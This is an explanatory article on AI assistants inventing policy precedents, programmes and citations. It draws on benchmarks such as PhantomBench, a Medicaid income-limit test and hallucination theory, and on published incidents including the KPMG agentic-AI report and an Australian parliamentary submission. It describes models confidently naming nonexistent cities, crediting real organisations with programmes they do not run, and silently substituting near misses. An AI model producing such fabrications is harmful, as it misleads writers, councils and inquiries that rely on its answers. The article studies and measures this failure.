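# Training AI assistants to say when they have no real example to give in policy and advocacy writing

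## What counts as an invented example

An invented example is a named policy, programme, platform, organisation or case that a text presents as real, although it does not exist or lacks the feature for which the text cites it. People who write policy briefs, consultation responses and campaign material use AI assistants to find precedents, such as a city that has tried a policy or a platform that already does a job. When an assistant has no real case to offer, it can say so, or it can supply a plausible name that looks just like a genuine one.

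Invented examples belong to a larger class of errors that researchers call hallucinations. *What are Hallucinations (in AI)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), applies the word to any incorrect, misleading or fabricated output that a system presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) limits it to plausible falsehoods. The narrower sense suits policy writing better, since an editor would probably cut an implausible precedent at once.

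### How a language model produces a name

Each of these assistants runs on a large language model, a program that reproduces statistical patterns in text. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), a guide for policymakers, describes three stages of training. First, the model learns to predict next or missing words in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. Developers then train it further on smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning), and finally adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements. To write an answer, the model breaks the request into tokens, which are mostly fragments of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

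No step in that loop looks anything up. The model produces the name of a city by the same calculation as the word "the", so a city that often appears in similar sentences can get a high probability whether or not it has the policy in question. Fourie and colleagues compare the model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation of a text instead of an exact number. Many assistants can now also search the web. The search results are added to the text that the model continues, which often helps, but the model still writes its answer token by token.

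Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Saying that a model "knows" a fact need only mean that it usually answers correctly when asked repeatedly, which researchers can measure. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, drew eight answers to each question from a model. They counted the fact as known if at least three quarters of the valid answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than a quarter were.

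### A request for three cities

Suppose a writer is preparing a briefing for a city council on a night delivery levy, a charge on lorries that unload in the city centre between midnight and five in the morning. The writer asks an assistant for three cities that have adopted one. Only City A has. City B bans night deliveries, and City C has no similar measure. The request contains a presupposition, or unstated assumption, that three such cities exist. For two of the three places on the list, it is a no-example case, meaning a request for a real example that the assistant cannot truthfully meet.

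An assistant that fills those places regardless can go wrong in four ways:

1. Invented name. It cites the Quiet Kerb Partnership, a body that runs a levy in several towns. There is no such body.
2. Invented programme. It credits City C, a real place with a real council, with a levy that the council never passed.
3. Invented feature. It describes City A's real levy and adds a 30% fall in noise complaints that nobody measured.
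4. Unlabelled illustration. It opens with the story of a port city whose residents now sleep through the night, and leaves out that the city is made up.

If the assistant openly marked the port city as made up, it would be a labelled hypothetical, which is fine. City B is a near miss, a real case that resembles the request but lacks the required feature. It becomes an invented example only if the assistant calls the ban a levy.

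Invented names can easily sound real. For a test in *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made thousands of names by recombining parts of the names of real events. The results included the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival and the Dock Hill miners' strike. Two fluent English speakers found such names about as plausible as the names of rare real things, though less specific.

*Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) provides evidence from policy of invented programmes, or at least of a closely related error. It tested two models, without search, on income limits in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The 153 questions covered three kinds of limit in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. On 10 of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave, twice in a row, a figure that was wrong for the state in question but currently right for another. GPT-5.6 Sol did so on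 25, for example by giving New York's limit for infants in New Mexico. These errors involve numbers rather than named precedents, but they also attribute one place's policy to another.

Feng also shows how easily a checker can overcount. Counting every wrong figure that matched another state's would have raised the totals to 37 and 47, but the additional figures also belonged to the state in question, from an earlier year or under another reporting convention. For example, Claude's 41% for parents in Oklahoma is Iowa's current standard, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018. By the same reasoning, a city that had a night levy and repealed it is an outdated example rather than an invented one, and adding a date corrects it.

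True inventions also differ in how an editor can fix them. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) separates statements that an editor can make true by changing a single name from statements about a wholly fabricated thing, which the editor has to delete. For example, changing City C to City A corrects the sentence in the draft, but a statement about the Quiet Kerb Partnership has to be deleted because no other name would make it true.

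An invented citation is a different fault, because it concerns the source and not the example, and either fault can occur without the other. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined a KPMG report that contained both cases. A reference on Škoda's voice assistant had the wrong title and date, but the article behind it supported the example. An article on the bank UBS existed under the title given, but it did not describe the use of AI for which the report cited it. A writer who only checks that the reference leads somewhere will therefore flag the supported Škoda example and miss the unsupported UBS one.

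### "I know of none" and "none exists"

When the writer asks for a second city, the assistant may know a fitting example, there may be one it doesn't know, there may be none, or the assistant may be unable to tell which of these is true. The last possibility concerns what the assistant can establish rather than what exists. An assistant without a search tool will usually be in this position when it can't recall a fitting case.

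Some evidence for this comes from research outside policy writing. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models declined to answer questions about made-up things, rare real things and common real things. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the refusal rate for made-up things correlated more strongly with the rate for rare things (0.78) than with the rate for common things (0.31). The models treated made-up things much like real things that few people have written about.

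The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) offers a similar scheme of four categories, and adds that a model may produce a fact under one phrasing of a question and miss it under another. Whether the assistant knows about City A can therefore depend on how the question is worded. The scheme's last category is knowledge that no human has, which is different from there being no example, since someone may know that no second city has the levy.

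"I know of none" is a claim about the assistant, while "none exists" is a claim about every city in the world and needs much more evidence. People who build databases have long had names for these two ways of reading a gap. The closed-world assumption treats whatever is missing from the database as false, and the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a database that lists Marie Curie as a Polish citizen. If someone asks whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is no. The open-world answer is "unknown", which is rightly cautious because the same database also omits her Russian and French citizenships.

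The closed reading is sound when the list is complete, as with a company's list of its own employees. A contradicting fact can also justify a "no". *Machine Knowledge* (2020) points out that we could deny that Bob Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu if we knew who did. For the levy, a national register in which every city must enter its road charges would justify a "no" for that country, and so would a law that forbids cities to levy them. A language model's training text is neither a complete register nor such a law. Even researchers who try to invent things cannot be sure those things don't exist. Jung and Gonen kept only names with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, but a web search on a subset of those names still flagged 4.6% as existing.

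### Abstention, false denial and calibration

Abstention means declining to supply all or part of what was requested, and saying so. The best answer to the three-city request is a partial abstention, in which the assistant gives City A and says it has no second or third. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this behaviour, also counts a response as abstention if it points out a problem with the question, such as the assumption that there are three cities. Answering the question as written, with no caveat, does not count.

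Other cases are less clear. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, counts a reply that declines and then guesses as partial abstention. "I can't confirm a second city, but it might be City C" would qualify, though it still gives the writer City C as a possible example. The survey does not count a reply that changes the question without saying so, so an assistant that answers with City B's ban and never mentions the difference has not abstained. Jung and Gonen call this silent substitution and note that the user is likely to overlook it.

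The opposite error is false denial, where the model tells the writer that no city has adopted the levy, or withholds City A despite knowing about it. The usual measure, the hallucination rate, doesn't count this error. It is the share of questions about non-existent things that a model answers as if the thing were real, so a model that refused every request would score zero. Among the six models that Jung and Gonen tested most fully, the three that abstained most on made-up things also tended to abstain more on real ones, so their good scores may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

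Calibration is the match between how confident a model is, or sounds, and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. To test calibration for the levy, one would collect every city that the assistant named while claiming to be 70% sure and check whether about seven in ten have the policy. A single answer about City C cannot show whether the assistant is well calibrated. Even if it is, about three in ten of those cities would still be wrong, but the writer would have been told that the assistant was unsure.

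### Why policy and advocacy writing invites the failure

A council that hesitates to be first is more likely to be persuaded by a named city than by another paragraph of argument. The writer, hoping for precedents, asks for three cities instead of asking whether there are any. Models are not very good at challenging the assumption that such cities exist. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which tested false statements in several languages, found that models pushed back less when a user was seeking information than when the user asked them to verify the statement. When models did object, they often mixed the objection with agreement, so a user could miss it. Those statements were not about policy, but a briefing writer's request is much closer to seeking information than to asking for verification.

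Precedents are often local, and local things leave few traces in training text. Aijaz and colleagues tested five open models on 791,060 facts drawn from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them little known outside the region. Between 67 and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language of the question. Going from a 12-billion to a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma nearly doubled the share of known facts but still left at least 80% unknown. The unknown facts were largely the same across models, so a second assistant may not be able to confirm a city that the first one named. The study did not focus on municipal schemes or test the strongest commercial models. Still, a pilot that one council ran for eighteen months has probably left less text behind than many subjects with their own encyclopedia articles.

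Two studies come closer to policy. *Place Matters* (2025) found that hallucination rates on legal questions varied with the place asked about, though it did not try to establish the cause. It suggests that rates may be higher still in much smaller jurisdictions. *PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on a large set of questions about Chinese and US national policy. On the US questions, the models scored 46 to 59% for recall of dates, provisions and organisations, and 66 to 77% for applying policy to a situation. The gap is only a rough guide because the two parts used partly different question formats. However, the recall questions were all multiple-choice or true/false, so the models were shown the right answer among the options, which does not happen when a writer asks a model to name three cities.

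Fourie and colleagues warn that fabricated material is hard to detect because the text around it is fluent and confident. A local precedent is also tedious to verify. A reader may have to search another city's council minutes, perhaps in another language, or call an official there, and few readers of a briefing will do either for one line in a list of three.

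## How often assistants invent examples

Invented examples have appeared in a consulting firm's report and in a submission to a parliament, and several governments have published references to research that does not exist. These cases show what the error looks like in print, but not how often it occurs. To measure that, researchers have to ask a model a fixed set of questions and count the errors. PhantomBench does this with made-up names. Depending on the model, assistants answered about 5 to 74% of the questions about made-up events, places and creative works as if they were real. Neither the published cases nor PhantomBench directly measures how often an assistant invents a precedent for a policy brief.

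### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on customer service around the world. Agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as rebooking a passenger, instead of only answering questions. All 45 of the report's citations were in one chapter, which illustrated the trend toward such systems with case studies from individual countries. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false references, found that only five citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 pointed to a real source but got its title or other details wrong, and 12 were too vague to trace.

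The company then compared the 33 sources it could trace with the case studies. It labelled 12 as supporting the case study, 7 as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. Of those 14, 11 fell short because they gave no evidence of AI agents. An article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN mentions only human agents. For the Japanese railway company JR East, KPMG cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI and was published years before anyone could buy AI agents.

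KPMG's case study on Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, described Verbund's AI agents analysing data in real time as part of an energy service. The closest source GPTZero could find was a press release about Verbund's venture capital unit investing in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up developing an AI platform for companies and industry. The press release doesn't mention AI agents, or the household appliances and electric cars in KPMG's account. The case study seems to have drawn on this real investment but credited Verbund with a more advanced version of Qurrent's product.

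A company may use AI agents even if the source doesn't mention them, so comparing a claim with its source cannot by itself establish that an example is invented. The organisation named in the example can confirm whether it is. The Financial Times asked four organisations about KPMG's claims, in an article that Swissinfo republished as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. KPMG had written that the bank UBS used AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance monitoring, which a spokesperson called "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways said the claim about its journey-planning agents was "not accurate".

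The other two replies were weaker denials. Transport for London called the claim about its agents "misleading", so part of it may be true. The report credited NHS Greater Manchester, part of the UK's health service, with agents that predicted readmissions, triaged patients and automated referrals. Its spokesperson said only that this "doesn't really align" with the apparent source, a press release about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer. UBS and the Swiss railways are therefore the strongest cases of invented examples in the report, since both are real organisations credited with programmes they do not run.

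GPTZero also found an invented feature outside the footnoted case studies. KPMG described Sara, an assistant used by the airline Emirates, as a mobile chatbot that could change a passenger's flight. Sara is actually a robot that Emirates introduced in 2023, and it cannot change bookings.

Putting the company's two sets of labels side by side shows how little an accurate citation revealed about the example:

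| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the case study | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported the case study. Five citations are too few to compare with the other rows, but an accurate citation clearly did not guarantee full support. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the 14 failures seems to be a footnote placed two paragraphs too late, and one source was labeled "partial support" only because a human researcher probably wouldn't have chosen such a poor source.

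GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for companies using agentic AI in different markets, and that the tool ended up "over-complying" by merging sources, exaggerating claims and adding agents where there were none. That would explain why agents were so often the missing part, since the request would have assumed that every market had a suitable case. But GPTZero inferred this from the pattern of errors and from its own AI detector, which rated several case studies as probably machine-written. It did not have the request or know which tool KPMG had used.

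KPMG took the report off its websites in June 2026 and began an investigation, as The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* describes. In its statement, the firm referred to its guidelines on responsible AI use but did not say whether anyone had used AI for the report.

The company making the accusation has a commercial interest, since its article ends by inviting readers to try its citation checker. It says the checker catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, but admits a higher rate of false alarms because the checker flags anything it can't verify online. The Financial Times verified the errors and the organisations gave their own responses, so the central finding doesn't depend on the product, though the figure of 14 out of 33 relies on the company's own judgement.

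### False case studies in an Australian inquiry

In 2023, a group of Australian accounting academics accused organisations of misconduct in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into the consulting industry. They were urging the inquiry to consider broad changes in regulation, including breaking up the four largest firms. One of them, James Guthrie, had used Google's chatbot Bard for part of the work, having first tried it that week. The Guardian's *Australian academics apologise for false AI-generated allegations against big four consultancy firms* (2023) reported that Bard generated several case studies of wrongdoing, which went into the submission. The submission went to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services, according to Ravlic's *AI is no substitute for traditional research* (2023).

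The academics accused KPMG of complicity in a "KPMG 7-Eleven wage theft scandal" that they said had led several partners to resign. They also wrote that KPMG had audited the Commonwealth Bank, which it never audited, during a financial planning scandal. They claimed that Deloitte, another of the four firms, had a financial planning scandal with the bank NAB and had falsified the accounts of the café chain Patisserie Valerie. Deloitte told the Senate that there had been no such scandal with NAB and that it had never audited Patisserie Valerie.

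One of the false claims resembles the Verbund case. According to the submission, the liquidators of Probuild, a collapsed building company, were suing Deloitte over a poor audit. ACS's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* explains that Deloitte was Probuild's administrator, not its auditor, and that nobody was suing it over the collapse. A reader who looked up the two names together would have found a real link between them.

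These examples are plainly invented, and the evidence that a chatbot produced them is much stronger than in the KPMG case, because Guthrie admitted it in a letter to the Senate. He apologised but said the group's "substantive arguments" and recommendations were still important. The case for breaking up the firms may well hold without the examples. But the inquiry had received them as evidence of misconduct, and parliamentary privilege protected the false accusations from a defamation suit. Google has since replaced Bard, so the episode is weak evidence of how current assistants behave.

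### Cases with only invented citations

In several other prominent cases, the reported problem was with the references. The most recent is a dispute over US grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. On 19 August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked new conditions that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had attached to these grants. The conditions would have required recipients to teach, among other things, "body literacy", HHS's term for understanding how a healthy body works.

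In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the grant notices cited studies that seemed "either not to exist or not to support the propositions" in question. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

Cooper did not find that anyone at HHS had used AI. The ruling was preliminary, and the remark is one sentence in a 61-page opinion. Cooper objected mainly to vague conditions and a lack of evidence and explanation. The numbers come from a declaration the plaintiffs filed. According to it, five of the seven articles could not be found as cited: two appeared to be completely made up, and three had titles similar to those of articles in other journals. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) attributes these counts to the judge, who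 had only quoted them.

The law required three quarters of the grant money to go to repeating programmes that had already proved effective. According to another declaration, which HHS had not contested, no existing programme both centred on body literacy and met the other conditions. HHS had acknowledged a "near absence" of teaching standards on the subject. Anyone asked for an example of a proven body literacy programme would therefore probably have had none to give. As far as the ruling shows, HHS did not invent a programme, but some of the research it cited in support of body literacy may not exist.

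South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy on 27 April 2026, a month after the cabinet approved it. The news outlet News24 had found that at least 6 of its 67 academic citations were fictitious. The journals were real, but editors at three of them confirmed that they had never published the articles, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, thought it most plausible that the drafters had used an AI tool and checked none of the references.

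Deloitte had to correct reports for two governments. One was a 237-page report on Australia's welfare system, which cited papers that don't exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Deloitte agreed to refund part of the $290,000 fee, and the revised version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service.

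The other was a 526-page report on health staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. It cited made-up papers, some attributed to real researchers who said they had never worked together. A spokesperson said that AI had not written the report but had supported "a small number of research citations" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

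The court quotation comes closest to an invented example, because the judgment is real but does not contain the quoted words. The other faults reported in these four documents are invented or inaccurate citations. The rest of the text may still contain invented examples. News24 checked a bibliography, and that kind of check would not reveal a policy falsely attributed to a real city.

### Why published cases give no rate

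Error rates in these documents don't show how often assistants invent examples, because the documents became known for containing errors. In the KPMG report, 42% of the traceable sources did not support the case study. In South Africa's draft, at least 9% of the academic citations were fictitious. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, by one count 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency were incorrect, or about 5%. Nobody knows how many other documents contained AI-supplied examples that were all correct, or how many inventions an editor removed before publication. The KPMG figure also depends heavily on what the firm asked for, which may have been something many of the companies didn't have.

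Whether anyone discovers an invented example depends on who happens to read the document. UBS knows which systems it runs and Deloitte knows which companies it has audited, so either could recognise a false claim about itself. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the errors in Deloitte's Australian report when he saw that it credited a professor at his own university with a book whose title was outside her field. He had never heard of the book and told the Associated Press that he thought it "sounded preposterous". If a briefing for another council credits City C with a night delivery levy, City C will probably never find out. Well-known organisations are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the cases that come to light, although models probably know least about local precedents.

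An invented example can also become harder to recognize as invented once it is published. GPTZero found that trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had covered the KPMG report and repeated some of its claims, and that ChatGPT and Gemini were citing the report in their answers. An assistant that repeats the claim about UBS from such a source has not invented anything, but it still gives the writer a false example.

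Researchers have at least checked a defined set of academic papers. The Next Web cites a study in *Nature* that found at least one potentially hallucinated citation in 2.6% of papers published in 2025, up from 0.3% the year before. This rate rises when more authors use AI and falls when they check more carefully, even if the models invent citations as often as before. Citations are also easier to check than examples of council programmes, because a checker can search a catalogue of titles but has no complete list of the programmes a council has run.

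### Testing models with made-up names

A controlled test avoids most of these problems because the researchers choose the questions and know the correct response in advance. For PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 names of things that do not exist. Of these, 25,510 are what they call entities, mostly events, with some places and creative works. To make them, they took phrases that recur in the names of one category and joined them to less common phrases from the same category. For example, they joined "Battle for", which recurs among historical events, to "Wagner" to make "Battle for Wagner", which has the form of a real battle's name.

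The other 36,901 are technical terms, most of them medical, made by replacing about half of the words in a real term. Sometimes the replacement is a blend of two existing words, as when "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry".

They then discarded every name that appeared, in any of four capitalization patterns, in the large document collection mentioned earlier. The collection ends in 2023, so it does not contain names coined later. To see how much this mattered, they ran further checks on a subset. A web search flagged some names as existing, and 6.9% had a variant that appeared in the collection. Excluding these names did not change the findings.

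The basic questions were whether the thing existed, what it was, when it began and where it was. The models answered in their own words, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer as an abstention or not. Answers that were not abstentions counted towards the hallucination rate.

To check the judging model, four people judged a sample of 120 answers. The model agreed with them at least as well as any one of them agreed with the others. It was also one of the models tested, so some of the answers it graded were its own.

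Six small models that anyone can download answered questions about the full set. The hallucination rate was 73.3% for Google's Gemma 3 12B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. These four models are roughly similar in size, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, but their rates differed by up to a factor of ten.

Jung and Gonen tested larger and commercial models on subsets. Made-up entities are the more useful comparison for policy writing, because programme names resemble the names of festivals or conferences more than those of diseases. The table shows an equally weighted average over the four questions for selected models. Most models had a much lower rate than their average when asked whether the thing existed.

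| Model | Type | Hallucination rate on made-up entities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | open, small | 5% |
| Qwen 3 14B | open, medium | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | commercial | 15% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | commercial | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open, large | 21% |
| Qwen 3 32B | open, large | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | commercial | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | commercial | 30% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | open, reasoning | 42% |
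| DeepSeek-R1 32B | open, reasoning | 49% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | open, reasoning | 51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | open, small | 74% |

Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate fell from 27% for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) to 10% for the 14-billion model, but was 27% again for the 32-billion model. The large Llama model had four times the rate of the small one, but it is also from a later release, so size may not be the only reason.

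Newer models were not reliably better either. Gemini 3.6 Flash did somewhat worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash, though both improved on the 2.5 models. Gemma 3 12B did far worse than its predecessor, Gemma 2 9B, which had a rate of 17%. The Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and the test did not include the strongest commercial models of late 2026. Its figures are therefore better evidence of how much models differ than of how well the best assistant available today performs.

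Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have the three worst rates after Gemma's. Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause, since GPT-OSS did better at medium effort than at low. But these figures count only finished answers, and at medium effort the model often ran out of space before finishing one. Developers also train reasoning models differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

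Results for specialised models are mixed, so a think tank can't assume that a model trained on its own subject will hallucinate less. MedGemma, a medical version of a small Gemma model, had a hallucination rate of 47% on made-up medical terms, against 90% for the general version. But SaulLM, a legal model based on a Mistral model, had a rate of 90% on made-up legal terms, against 64% for the general model. Training on a field's documents may teach a model what the field's terms sound like without teaching it which ones exist.

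A low hallucination rate is of little use if the model also refuses to discuss real things. To test this, Jung and Gonen asked the same questions about common real things, which appeared at least 500 times in their collection, and rare ones, which appeared at most 15 times. The small models that did best on made-up names also tended to decline more often on real ones, so Llama 3.1 8B's 5% in the table is less impressive than it looks.

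Jung and Gonen also sorted the abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting a similar name or asking for more context. They measured how much the mix of types differed between made-up, rare and common things, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The mixes for made-up and rare things were similar, with a median distance of 0.09, while the mix for common things was about 0.4 from both. When models abstained on common things, they more often responded as if the thing existed but did not give the date or place.

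Some of those refusals are correct, since a scientific term, for example, may have no place of discovery. The abstention rate on common things therefore overstates false denial. The hallucination rate understates how much false material reaches the user, because an assistant can abstain on the made-up name and still give false details about something else.

Jung and Gonen list several earlier tests that also used artificial names, including HalluLens (2025). They note that most of these tests either cover few fields or rely on a language model to make up the names.

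### From made-up names to policy examples

PhantomBench differs from a policy request because it gives the model a made-up name, and the model only has to notice that it doesn't recognise it. When a writer asks for three cities with a night delivery levy, the request contains no false name. The assistant goes wrong if it makes one up or attaches the levy to a real city that lacks it. Models could be better or worse at avoiding this than at spotting a made-up name such as the Battle for Wagner, and we can't tell which from the hallucination rate.

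PhantomBench also differs in subject matter, since it includes made-up elections and social issues such as strikes but no policies or public programmes. It tests models on their own, whereas many assistants now search the web before answering. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helped commercial assistants abstain when asked about made-up names, but they did not measure by how much.

Feng's Medicaid test, described earlier, used real policy questions and comes closer to the City C error, in which an assistant attributes one place's policy to another. But every state has an income limit, so each question had a true answer and the test did not include any no-example cases.

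A direct test would have to phrase the request as a writer does, by asking for a place or organisation that has done a certain thing. Researchers could prepare each request in three matched versions:

1. A well-documented programme meets the request. The assistant might have to name a city that charges cars to enter its centre.
2. Only an obscure programme meets it. The request might be for a town that charges cars on market days, where the researchers know of one from its council minutes.
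3. No programme meets it. The request might be for a city that charges lorries for night deliveries, in a country whose law forbids such charges.

The versions should cover the same policy areas and countries in similar wording. Otherwise a difference in the answers might only mean that transport is an easier subject than housing.

The third version takes the most work because the researchers need proof that no real example exists. Besides the laws and complete registers mentioned earlier, dates can sometimes provide that proof. JR East could not have bought an AI agent in 2019, and no council could have run a scheme in 2019 under powers that parliament granted in 2024.

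The test would report two error rates:

invention rate = no-example requests answered with an invented example ÷ all no-example requests

false denial rate = false denials ÷ all requests that a real programme meets

To calculate these rates, the researchers would also need to test what each model has learned. If a model hasn't learned about the town with the market-day charge, the request is a no-example case for that model, even though the town exists. "I know of none" is then a correct answer, while "no town does this" is a false denial. If the model has learned about the town, both answers are false denials. Researchers could check by asking the model about the town by name several times, much as Aijaz and colleagues did with their facts. The second rate would then reveal if an assistant avoided inventing examples by withholding those it had learned.

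When a request asks for several examples, each one should be scored separately. If only City A qualifies, an assistant makes no error if it stops after City A and one error if it adds City C. Outdated examples should have their own category, since Feng's results show how much they can inflate the count. People would have to check the answers against council records, because models tend to lack the same facts about obscure programmes and would judge each other's answers poorly.

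The test would need several hundred no-example requests to be useful. If an assistant invented an example in 10 of 100 such requests, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of invention would be about 6 to 17%, which is too wide to tell many assistants apart. If it invented an example in 40 of 400, the interval would be about 7 to 13%.

To estimate how often an assistant will invent examples for them, writers also need to know how many of their requests are ones where it has no real example to give. If one request in five is like this, and the assistant invents an example in 30% of those, then about 6 in every 100 requests would produce an invented example, even if the assistant made no mistakes on the others. With the same assistant, a team that asks about municipal pilots would see more invented examples than one that mostly asks about well-known national policies.

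## Why a model supplies a name it does not have

In a small test, three assistants were asked what the initials PGGB stood for and could say they didn't know. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The test appears in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revision of their 2025 paper.

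A model invents examples because of the text it learns from, the way it recognises names, and the way developers score it. Researchers have studied these causes with birthdays, athletes and film titles, but not with policy precedents, so applying their results to policy briefs is an inference.

### Errors from error-free text

False statements in the text used for pretraining, the first stage of training, can lead to false answers. But Kalai and colleagues proved that a model would make errors even if every statement it learned from were true.

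Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half false ones of the same form, picked at random. The model can act as a judge of this pile. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. Then:

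error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text. Part of the proof is simple counting. Each false statement that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts 30% of the false statements must also write false statements more than 30% of the time.

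Suppose one city in 1,000 has a night delivery levy, and the training text contains no clue to which one. The model gives each city a probability of 1/1,000. This is just under the judge's threshold of 1/999, so the judge rejects every statement, including the true one, and misjudges half the pile. With δ at zero, the formula gives 2 × ½ − 1/999, or about 99.9%, which is also how often this model would name the wrong city.

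A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would predict text very badly. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model that gives the accepted statements too much or too little total probability can improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem either, probably because they reflect what the writers didn't know rather than what the model doesn't know.

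A small δ means that the model is calibrated to its training text, not that its stated confidence matches the truth. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated to its training text, because it has to say "I know of none" more often than that text would lead it to. They are not recommending that it misstate its confidence.

The argument also helps predict which facts a model will get wrong. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can learn a birthday only from text that states it. For facts without a pattern, the share of statements that are the only mention of their fact can be used to estimate how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model (one fresh from pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

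Local programmes can be treated in the same way. Suppose the training text contains a million statements about which scheme a particular town runs:

| Schemes | Mentions of each | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 well-known | 300 | 600,000 |
| 50,000 lesser-known | 4 | 200,000 |
| 200,000 obscure | 1 | 200,000 |

One statement in five is the only mention of its scheme. If people asked about schemes in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about a fifth of their questions would concern schemes missing from the text. A base model would usually answer those questions anyway, and wrongly. A model may reproduce a fact that it saw once, so the 200,000 obscure schemes are not themselves the errors. They suggest that many other schemes are missing from the text, just as species that a naturalist has spotted only once suggest that many others are still unseen. Writers looking for local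 precedents probably ask about obscure towns more often than the text mentions them, so their error rate would be higher.

Kalai and colleagues can guarantee only a lower figure. Besides δ, their theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of statements. For a million statements, this is almost 12 percentage points, leaving a guaranteed error rate of about 8%. For 100 million, it is about 1.5 points, leaving 18.5%. The theorem also subtracts 2 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. This hardly matters when a model could name any of thousands of towns, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

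Local policy is also less arbitrary than birthdays. A port city is more likely than a ski resort to charge lorries, so a model can guess better than chance. The same pattern probably makes its wrong guesses more believable.

Kalai and colleagues argue, against some other researchers, that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As they point out, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, but it would be little use to someone looking for an unfamiliar precedent. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or miss some valid ones. An assistant that named only the best-documented cities would rarely invent one, but it would never find a lesser-known town that charges cars on market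 days.

### How familiar names switch off "I can't answer"

After pretraining, developers train models to admit when they have no answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this training on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they had the model continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked about Batkin's sport in a conversation, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him as a sports figure.

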